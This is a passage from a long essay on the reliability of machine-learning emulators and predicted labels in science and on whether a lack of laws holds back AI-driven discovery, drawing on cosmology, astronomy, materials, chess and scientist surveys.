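They conclude that the problem has no simple fix, since checking every result with full simulations would make the emulator pointless. This is too pessimistic, because cosmologists can test an emulator before they know the result. *Cubic Galileon Gravity on Nonlinear Scales with Hi-COLA for LSST Year 1* (2026) describes the usual method. The team runs a full simulation with known parameters, treats its output as if it were an observation, and analyses it with the emulator. Any difference between the recovered and the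 true parameters is the emulator's bias. The team runs this test whether or not the eventual result is surprising.

These tests do find errors. In *First Constraints from Marked Angular Power Spectra with Subaru Hyper Suprime-Cam Survey* (2025), the analysis of simulated data gave shifted values for the density of matter, and the researchers left finding the cause to later work. In *Cosmological Inference with Cosmic Voids and Neural Network Emulators* (2025), tests on simulations with finer resolution than the training set gave a slightly wrong value for how strongly matter clumps together. Leaving out the largest voids removed the error but made the result less precise.

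An emulator most needs to be accurate near the parameters that fit the observations, and a team can run extra simulations there, wherever those parameters turn out to lie. This is possible even though Hogg and Villar are right that no finite set of tests can cover every starting condition. After a first analysis, *Cosmological Constraints from Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Cluster Lensing and Abundances* (2025) doubled its training set with simulations from the region that the data favoured. The remaining emulator error was at most about 4%, against errors of 10% to 20% in the data. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a 4% emulator error raises a 15% data error to only 15.5%.

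If the analysis goes outside the training range, the result is a wrong parameter value with an error bar that is too small. Published error estimates are of limited use in detecting this. *KiDS-1000* (2026) notes that its emulator becomes less accurate farther from the training simulations, while a common method applies the same average error everywhere. The paper calls the best way to include emulator error an open question.

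An emulator can also copy the faults of its simulation. *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) points out that a solver leaves numerical errors in the data. If the held-out data come from the same solver, a network that reproduces those errors may score better than one that is closer to the real physics. At least some of the test simulations should therefore come from a different or more accurate solver.

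### When an emulator saves time

Even an accurate emulator is useful only if it saves more computing than it uses. McGreivy and Hakim recommended reporting how many runs this takes, and Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, developed the idea into a standard measure:

break-even number of runs = (cost of training data + cost of training) / (cost of one solver run − cost of one network run)

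The network must be compared with a solver run of the same accuracy. Huang, Wang and colleagues measured these costs for a Fourier neural operator on fluid flow through porous rock. On a coarse grid, the solver took 8.9 milliseconds per run and the network took 0.68. Producing 1,000 training examples took about 9 seconds and training took about 245 seconds, so the network began to save time after roughly 31,000 runs. On a grid eight times finer in each direction, this break-even point rose to about 920,000 runs. The network was slower on the finer grid but hardly more accurate, so the coarse solver was still the right comparison.

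Zhang, Marwah and colleagues found that the number can also reach hundreds of thousands on simple test problems but falls as the physics gets harder, for instance when the flow is more turbulent. This is compatible with the porous rock result, because a finer grid does not make the physics harder. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the time per run. The solver was about 36 times faster than the network on the problem that needed the least computation, while the network was three times faster on the one that needed the most.

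The choice between a network and a solver also depends on the accuracy needed. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared networks with well-chosen solvers on flow through rock, flow in two dimensions and the air pressure on a car, without counting the computation used for training. In all three cases the networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy and the solvers were better at high accuracy. Adding data or enlarging the networks helped less and less. An engineer might therefore use a network to compare thousands of car shapes and then simulate the best few in full.

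### Predicted labels and later averages

The second harm Hogg and Villar describe occurs when scientists treat predictions as measurements. For example, astronomers have precise ages for only a few stars, so they train a network on those and use it to predict the ages of many others from their spectra. They publish the results as a catalogue, and other astronomers calculate averages from it.

A simplified example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that the stars in a survey are 7 billion years old on average, with a standard deviation of 2 billion. A spectrum gives a reading x that is correct on average but has a random error of 2 billion years. The prediction with the smallest squared error is then

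predicted age = 7 + λ(x − 7), where λ = 2² / (2² + 2²) = ½

It moves each reading halfway towards the average. This is sensible for an individual star because it reduces the typical error from 2 billion years to 1.4 billion.

Now an astronomer wants the average age of 1,000 stars in the outer galaxy. Their true ages average 4 billion years, with a standard deviation of 1 billion. The predicted ages will average 7 + ½(4 − 7) = 5.5 billion years. The astronomer also has precise ages, each with an error of 1 billion years, for another 50 stars from the same region.

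| Data used | Expected average (billion years) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 predicted ages | 5.5 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 readings x | 4.0 | 0.07 |
| 50 precise ages | 4.0 | 0.20 |

The average prediction is wrong by more than 40 times its standard error. Adding more stars would increase this ratio, because the standard error would shrink while the shift of 1.5 billion years would remain.

In Hogg and Villar's own simulation, each spectrum has 110 numbers, and stars farther from the galaxy's centre are younger. They trained a small network on 4,096 stars and applied it to 100,000 more from the same population. Its predictions for individual stars showed no strong bias. But when they averaged the predictions by distance from the centre, the averages at the inner and outer edges were off by as much as 30 times the standard error. The averages from the 4,096 training stars alone were consistent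 with the truth, so Hogg and Villar advise using only those.

Hogg's blog post *biases from machine learning* (2023) goes further, saying that the average of 1,000 predicted ages is nothing like an unbiased estimate. That is true for a group that differs from the training stars as a whole, but in the example, predictions for 1,000 stars chosen at random from the whole survey would have the correct average of about 7.

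*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) shows for linear regression that errors in the inputs pull high predictions down and low ones up, however large the training set is. The effect matters when the natural range of the inputs is less than about ten times their error.

The readings in the table's second row suggest one solution. Their errors cancelled because the readings had not yet been moved towards the survey's average. A real spectrum does not come with such a reading, but astronomers can model how a star's age affects its spectrum and calculate how probable the observed spectrum would be at each age. Hogg and Villar recommend combining these probabilities, called likelihoods, instead of the predicted ages, but most regression networks do not provide likelihoods.

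### Correcting the bias with a random sample

Hogg and Villar write that, to their knowledge, neither harm can be easily corrected. For predicted labels, statisticians have a correction that works if someone measures a random sample of the cases. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) traces one version, prediction-powered inference, to work from 2023. For an average, it amounts to

corrected average = average prediction + average of (measured − predicted) in the sample

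In the star example, the 50 precise ages would on average be 1.5 billion years below their predictions. Subtracting this difference from 5.5 billion gives 4.0 billion years, with a standard error of about 0.22 billion. This removes the bias, but the result is no more precise than using the 50 ages alone, because the predictions were too poor to help.

The correction is worthwhile when the predictions are better. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) applies a related method to the wage gap between men and women in Stockholm in 1920, using a model that infers each person's gender. The true gap, on a logarithmic scale, is −0.82. Correcting the predictions with the real gender of a random tenth of the people gave an estimate of −0.814, with a confidence interval 36% narrower than that tenth alone gave. *Machine Learning-Based Estimation of Cumulants of Chiral Condensate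 via Multi-Ensemble Reweighting* (2026) describes the same kind of correction, which physicists use when they simulate quarks.

The sample must be random, or at least have known chances of selection. In astronomy, as Hogg and Villar note, the objects with good labels are usually those that were easiest to measure. In the social sciences, suitable samples often do not exist, according to *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026), and classifiers with error rates below 1% can still cause substantial bias. The kind of error also matters. In an application in *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), all of the bias came from cases the classifier missed rather than from its false alarms.

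Before using predicted labels in a later calculation, researchers should measure a random sample from each group it will compare. If the new cases also lie outside the training range, the bias can be much larger and may have either sign, and a correction based on cases inside that range will not remove it. The error bars on individual predictions do not reflect this bias. Researchers who average a thousand predictions usually treat the errors as independent, so the calculated uncertainty shrinks even though averaging does not reduce the shared error.

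### Effects that scientists want to remove

Hogg and Villar defend using machine learning for anything that a scientist needs to model well but does not need to understand. For example, maps of the oldest light in the universe also contain light from the Milky Way. Cosmologists remove the Milky Way's light with flexible models, and they do not need to know what the fitted parameters mean. Flexible models can also describe the patterns that telescopes and detectors leave in the data.

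They argue that a very flexible model can even make a conclusion more cautious. Suppose an astronomer suspects that a planet is dimming a star, but the camera's sensitivity also drifts. If a very flexible network used to model the drift still cannot account for the dimming, the case for the planet is stronger.

A flexible model used to correct data may also remove a real effect, such as the 43 arcseconds in Mercury's motion. An astronomer can measure this risk without understanding the network, by adding an artificial planet to the data and checking how much of its signal remains after the correction.

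Hogg and Villar also accept networks for decisions that must be very fast, such as which particle collisions to record. The laboratory then has to keep an exact copy of the network so that analysts can later run simulated events through it and find out which kinds it tended to discard.

### Screening candidates for testing

If a laboratory tests every candidate before using it, a wrong prediction wastes one test. If one protein design in ten works, as in OpenAI's experiments, testing 30 independent designs gives a 96% chance of at least one success. A network can help choose candidates even outside its training range if it ranks them better than chance. ALIGNN, for example, made large errors in predicting the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds but still ranked the compounds fairly well.

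The larger loss is the good candidates that the network ranks too low, which go unnoticed because nobody tests them. A laboratory can estimate this loss by also testing a few low-ranked candidates at random. Confidence scores only have to rank the candidates usefully, and the laboratory can check the ranking against its results as they come in.

All of this depends on researchers running the tests. *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* in which researchers trained a model on 22 million enzymes and used it to predict the unknown functions of 450 enzymes. They checked three of the predictions in the laboratory. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had already disproved one of the predictions in her own experiments, and she went on to find hundreds of errors. A public database already contained 135 of the supposedly new results.

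Three checks were too few to show that the predictions were reliable. Even if three randomly chosen predictions had all been right, an error rate as high as 63% would still have been consistent with that result at the usual 95% level. A list of untested predictions is in effect a set of measurements, so it needs to be checked with the same kind of random sample as the star catalogue.

### Forecasts for new conditions

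Forecasts for conditions that have not yet occurred are the hardest case, because people may have to act before the forecasts can be tested. A network that never predicts a very strong cyclone could leave a city unprepared. Uncertainty estimates would help if they grew whenever the network was outside its training range, but the common methods do not reliably produce estimates that do this.

One method is to train several networks from different starting weights and compare their predictions. ReLU networks fitted to the inverse-square force would probably all extrapolate along roughly the same tangent, and so agree on a wrong answer. Because the networks share an inductive bias, their agreement is weak evidence that it suits the problem.

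A Gaussian process, another common kind of emulator, has an uncertainty that grows by design. With a single exact measurement at distance d, and the usual choice of smoothness, the standard deviation of the prediction is

s√(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²))

where s is the typical variation of the function and ℓ is the distance over which its values stay similar. Near the measurement this is close to zero, and far away it levels off at s. The user often sets s, and the value to which distant predictions return, from the training data.

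| Function measured from 1 to 2 | Prediction far from the data | True value at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/r² | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.01 |
| x² | 2.3 ± 0.9 | 100 |

The wide interval in the first row is a useful warning, although the true value is still 2.4 standard deviations from the prediction. In the second row it is more than 100 standard deviations away. The error bar correctly indicates that there is no nearby data, but its size is based on the old range and does not account for a function that keeps growing.

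Confidence scores that a network learns during training may not fall when its predictions are wrong. About half of AlphaFold 3's most confident predictions for altered proteins still put the ligand in a binding site that researchers had changed to prevent binding. Ensembles of forecasts can also miss the actual outcome. Some heat records were hotter than every forecast in WeatherNext 2's ensemble.

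No calculation from the training data alone can fix this, so forecasters need evidence from outside the range of that data. They can imitate the change by training without the strongest storms or the warmest years and then testing on them, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones. They can also compare the network with a physics-based model under the new conditions. A hybrid model needs the same tests, because its learned part can fail even though its equations still hold.

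We have no measurements of a much warmer climate to test predictions against, so disagreement between models of different designs may be the best available warning that a prediction is wrong. Three of the eight models in *AIMIP Phase 1* predicted that the land would cool as the seas warmed. Several copies of any one of those three might all have predicted the same cooling, and so given no warning.

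## Whether missing laws hold back AI-driven discovery

Forecasters would benefit greatly from a law that held in a much warmer climate as well as in the present one. Many researchers draw a broader conclusion from cases like this, that a lack of laws is what holds back discovery with AI. Their argument has three premises:

1. Laws help discovery in four ways. They carry over to new problems, show scientists where to experiment, expose errors, and give other people something to build on.
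2. Fitted networks do not supply laws.
3. Nothing else gives this help as well as laws do.

If all three are true, scientists who rely on fitted networks alone will discover less than they could. But missing laws are the bottleneck only if they also slow scientists down more than a shortage of experiments, data or time to check results does.

The second premise is roughly true of a newly trained network. But researchers have extracted formulas from some networks, and language models can now propose as many formulas as anyone wants to test. The argument therefore depends mostly on the other two premises and on how the bottlenecks compare.

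### The case for laws

Carla Gomes, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues for the first premise in detail in *Knowledge-Centric AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Gomes points out that Newton's laws, based on experiments and observations on Earth, also applied to the planets. Newton also used Kepler's orbits, so his laws extended less far beyond the data behind them than this example suggests. Scientists also use a theory to decide where to look next, by searching for small disagreements between it and their data. Good data are slow to collect in much of science, and Gomes thinks it is a mistake to expect enough data to make such knowledge unnecessary.

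Her best example concerns materials that use sunlight to make fuel. Laboratories can produce thousands of samples quickly, but it takes much longer to work out which crystals each sample contains. Researchers shine X-rays at a sample and record the angles at which they come out most strongly. Bragg's law connects these angles to the crystal:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the spacing between layers of atoms and θ is the angle. If a few foreign atoms widen the spacing by 1%, a peak at 15° moves to about 14.85°. In a mixture of several crystals, many of these shifted peaks overlap.

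Gomes and her colleagues built Bragg's law into a network, along with rules about which crystals can occur together. They used it to find the structure of a set of bismuth, copper and vanadium oxides, which human experts had been unable to do. One mixture of three crystals responded to light better than a leading pure material, although researchers had assumed that mixtures perform worse.

This example shows that laws help discovery, but Bragg's law dates from 1913. The team found a better material without finding a new law, so this isn't evidence that a lack of new laws held back the search.

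Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that when a theory in fundamental physics keeps failing, physicists can ask which of its assumptions is wrong and replace it, whereas a network that only predicts has no stated assumptions, so its developers can only train it again. Shalyt and colleagues also point out that Einstein built general relativity from abstract principles, not from data on Mercury's orbit. He worked out a theory that satisfied those principles and then looked for tests. They write that, as of July 2026, no AI had made a discovery in physics that rested on a new principle or mathematical framework.

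But they attribute this to AI's poor judgement rather than a lack of laws. They think AI systems can produce plenty of new ideas but are bad at telling which ones are worth years of work, partly because physicists rarely write down how they decide this. They also accept that much of chemistry and biology may have no simple law to find, because processes at different scales of size or energy are hard to separate in those fields.

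In an article summarised by Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, predicts that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* reports that an AI model has already found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, and that nobody understands why it works.

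Krenn's objection is mainly about the purpose of physics. An unexplained detector design could still find more gravitational waves, and physicists can check it with the known equations of optics. But engineers who do not know why it works will find it hard to apply the same trick to another instrument (the fourth kind of help in the first premise). Krenn expects that new tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into pieces that people can follow.

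In mathematics, an AI has already made a discovery that people understood only later. Shalyt and colleagues describe how Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one can reverse a set of polynomial equations. Fable's counterexample was hard to understand at first, but others later worked out how it was built and restated it in geometric terms.

### Whether anything else can do the same work

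Laws are hardest to replace when a problem lies outside the range of the training data. Some networks extrapolate, as the video generators did with longer pendulums, but their developers learned this only by testing them. A law with a stated scope gives some indication in advance of where it should hold.

Networks are a better substitute for laws when the task is choosing experiments. Researchers can use a model to identify the most informative measurement, have an automated laboratory make it, and then update the model with the result. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, notes that researchers recently used this approach to greatly reduce the testing needed to assess how long batteries last. The method works when scientists already know which conditions to vary. It would not have led Le Verrier to look for another planet, because a network fitted to the known planets has no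 input for an unknown one.

Checking a random sample of a network's predictions can show how often the network is wrong. A law can reveal more, because a single good observation may conflict with it, and that conflict can point to the cause of the error.

Biologists have used the protein structures AlphaFold predicts in a great deal of later work without knowing how the network produces them, much as sailors once used tables of the Moon's position. But they cannot take a principle out of the network and use it in a different theory.

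The third premise is therefore strongest for unfamiliar conditions and new theories, but weak for searches among known options, which make up much of the work in drug discovery and materials science.

### When prediction is enough

The statistician Leo Breiman defended prediction in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He wrote that most statisticians assume a simple formula for how nature produced the data and then interpret its constants. If the formula fits badly, their conclusions describe the formula and may be wrong about nature. He preferred to treat nature's mechanism as unknown, find whatever method predicts best, and then study that method to learn about nature.

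One of his examples used 19 measurements from 155 hepatitis patients to predict who would survive. Logistic regression, the standard method, was wrong for 17.4% of patients. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was wrong for 12.3% and identified two important measurements that logistic regression had not. The model that was harder to interpret therefore gave better information about the disease. But a measurement that helps predict death does not necessarily cause it, so doctors would still need other evidence before treating patients differently.

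Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein go further in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020). They argue that brains, like artificial networks, fit the world directly rather than discovering the simple rules behind it. With enough parameters and enough varied experience, a brain can handle new situations by interpolation. Evolution similarly produces well-adapted animals without representing any principle of design.

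Defenders of direct fitting accept that it extrapolates poorly, but argue that a wide enough range of experience leaves few cases that require extrapolation. This is plausible for recognising faces, since people see thousands of them from every angle, but less so for studying a new alloy or a warmer planet, because discovery often starts where there are few examples or none.

Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind is more optimistic about what prediction can do for science. Kohli (2026) describes "root node" problems, which block progress on many others, and argues that "machine intuition" is already solving some of them. His main example is protein structure. If good structure predictions removed an obstacle for thousands of other projects, the lack of a theory of folding did not prevent that progress. However, Kohli is describing his own company's work and chose its successes as examples.

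IFP makes a related case for "natural law models", its term for networks such as AlphaFold that learn from experiments or physical simulations. Despite their name, these models need not contain a final theory in the form of an equation, according to IFP. It expects them to produce partial representations and useful approximations that guide further work. It also grants that weather models such as GenCast have not discovered any new weather phenomena, though they help farmers and disaster planners.

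### Opaque models as guides

Philosophers of science have asked whether scientists can learn from a model they do not understand. Eamon Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) relies on an old distinction between coming up with an idea and justifying it. If a network only suggests the idea, its opacity does no harm, because scientists can justify the idea by other means.

One of his cases comes from knot theory. In 2021, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to take measurements of a knot's geometry and predict its signature, a number that comes from algebra. The predictions were accurate enough to suggest that the geometry and the signature were related. The mathematicians then found which measurements most affected the predictions and guessed a formula. Their first guess was wrong, but they corrected it and proved a theorem.

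In this case the network helped mathematicians decide where to look, which is one of the things laws are supposed to do. The network did not have to supply a theorem itself, but the result was still an explicit theorem, so the case does not show that mathematics can do without laws. Mathematicians could also settle the matter with a proof, whereas a biologist with a similar hint would need experiments.

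Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to understanding is usually a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world, which she calls "link uncertainty". Doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to what they understand. An equally opaque network said to identify sexual orientation from photographs of faces has no such support, since it may be responding to grooming or lighting.

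Sullivan's position fits the tests of protein models. Biologists learned much about the limits of co-folding models by altering binding sites, without being able to interpret the models' weights. But the evidence that links a network to the world often comes from existing theory. In these tests, it came from chemists' knowledge of what the alterations should do. Opaque models may therefore work best in subjects that already have some laws.

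Krenn and his colleagues had earlier allowed for several such routes. According to *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they described AI as a possible "computational microscope", a source of inspiration or an agent of understanding. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) explains that in the first two roles, people do the understanding, using material the machine provides.

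### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People may also be able to learn from a network without anyone turning its knowledge into a formula. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) using AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal activations, such as patterns that occurred with a particular kind of plan. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. They then selected positions that illustrated each concept well.

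Four grandmasters took part in three phases. First they chose moves in a set of positions. Then they saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions. Finally they chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
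| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, and then brought it back. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, which allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster found none of the four plans based on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. With another concept, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson but missed it in a different position afterwards.

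Together the players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, though the fourth player solved only one more position than before. If the two sets of positions were equally hard and each answer were independent, a combined improvement this large would arise by chance about one time in forty. But Schut and colleagues say the difficulty may have varied, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions.

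The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the reasons for the moves. This is modest evidence that people can gain knowledge from a network without a law, or even a rule stated in words. Newsroom America reports doubts about doing the same in science, because chess puzzles have no obvious equivalent there and scientists would not be satisfied with a skill they could not explain to their colleagues. AlphaZero also evaluates chess moves extremely well, whereas a scientific network can give wrong answers with high confidence outside its training range, and people who learned from it would then learn the mistake.

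### Experiments, data and checking

Even if laws are useful, something else may be slowing discovery more. Suppose that one part of a project takes a share p of the total time and that AI makes this part s times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If analysis and thinking take 30% of a project's time and AI makes them ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.37 times faster, because the laboratory work that fills the other 70% takes as long as before.

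In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years.

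The bottleneck varies by field. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as the bottleneck, and about a third did in the physical sciences and engineering. Robots can help, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are expensive and can run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

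These figures are consistent with the argument for laws, because a law can reduce the number of experiments. If a new law let the scientists in the example above skip half of their laboratory work, the project would speed up by a factor of 1.54, more than it gained from faster thinking. An accurate network could save the same work for familiar kinds of samples, so the backlog alone does not show whether a law or a network would help more.

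A lack of data can make it harder both to train networks and to find laws. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of measured structures that dates from 1971. IFP thinks developers have already used most of the easily available datasets of this quality, and that other fields will need new measurements, common formats and sometimes new instruments.

Someone then has to check the results. Among the surveyed scientists who save time with AI, almost nine in ten spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) lists questions that AI agents raise for research policy, and the first is about validating the agents' ideas.

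Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that symbolic regression and language models produce so many formulas that the difficulty is now distinguishing the meaningful ones from those that merely fit the data. On this view, scientists lack a quick way to recognise the right law. The language models that gained little from generating more formulas had the same problem.

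The AI-Descartes system automates part of the work of checking proposed laws. It finds formulas in data and then uses a theorem prover to test whether they follow from known theory. This should catch many bad formulas, but it could also reject a revolutionary one. General relativity does not follow from Newton's laws, so a program that treated those laws as fixed would have rejected Einstein's theory. Cornelio and colleagues also acknowledge that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms.

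Physicists described a similar limit in late 2026, although AI had become very good at their calculations. Kagan-Kans reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of a doctoral thesis that had required a year and 500 pages of work by hand. The physicist Suvrat Raju told him that AI could more or less do the hardest well-defined calculations that people can do.

Calculation alone cannot show which theory is true. Theorists often propose conflicting ideas that all agree with the experiments so far, according to Чанг (2026) in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, a Russian translation of a New York Times article. Marcela Carena, director of the Perimeter Institute in Canada, says that theories have to be tested against nature because a theory can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. AI has gone much further in mathematics, where a proof is enough, and the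 article mentions the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The contrast between mathematics and physics suggests that experiments and checking matter a great deal. But the comparison is imperfect, because mathematicians also start from known axioms, while physicists have to find theirs. Shalyt and colleagues propose a better test. Researchers could train an AI only on what physicists knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, or give it invented worlds with hidden laws. If it passed such tests but found nothing comparable in real physics, the remaining theories might be too complex or too hard to test. So far even leading models have failed in many invented worlds, so their ability to find laws is also a limit.

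### What surveys and citation counts can show

Surveys will tend to reveal shortages of equipment and time more readily than shortages of theory, because they record what scientists notice about their own work. A biologist who notices that samples are piling up cannot easily tell that an undiscovered law would have made half of them unnecessary.

A growing backlog could mean that scientists have more good ideas than they can test, or that AI has given them more bad ones. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, although he suspects that many are worth considering. Hall adds that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

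Records of how scientists use AI avoid some of these problems but raise others. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most for tasks it already did well, and less for the problems they considered hardest. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Heavy use of AI for writing does not mean that writing was holding research back.

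Researchers' expectations of AI vary with the question and with who answers it. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but these were scientists who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which only 22% of US researchers thought that AI would improve the quality of their work. Both groups could be right, since AI could speed up discovery without improving the quality of research.

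In the largest study of publications, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics was about 5% narrower in research that used AI, and papers that cited the same AI work were less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data.

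That explanation implies that discovery is limited by a lack of data, not a lack of laws. The study cannot establish the cause, however, because it did not randomly assign scientists to use AI. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt AI and would have published more anyway, and subjects with plenty of data may attract both AI and many researchers. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, most of the scientists reported broader and more ambitious research agendas, but about half said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

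A direct test would give some laboratories a fitted network and similar laboratories the same network plus a formula extracted from it. It would then count the discoveries in each group that held up in experiments, especially on new kinds of samples. Even a trial of AI tools alone needs reliable data. In 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT reported that an AI tool had greatly increased the number of new materials discovered in a company's laboratory. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) now carries an editor's note that MIT has no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research.
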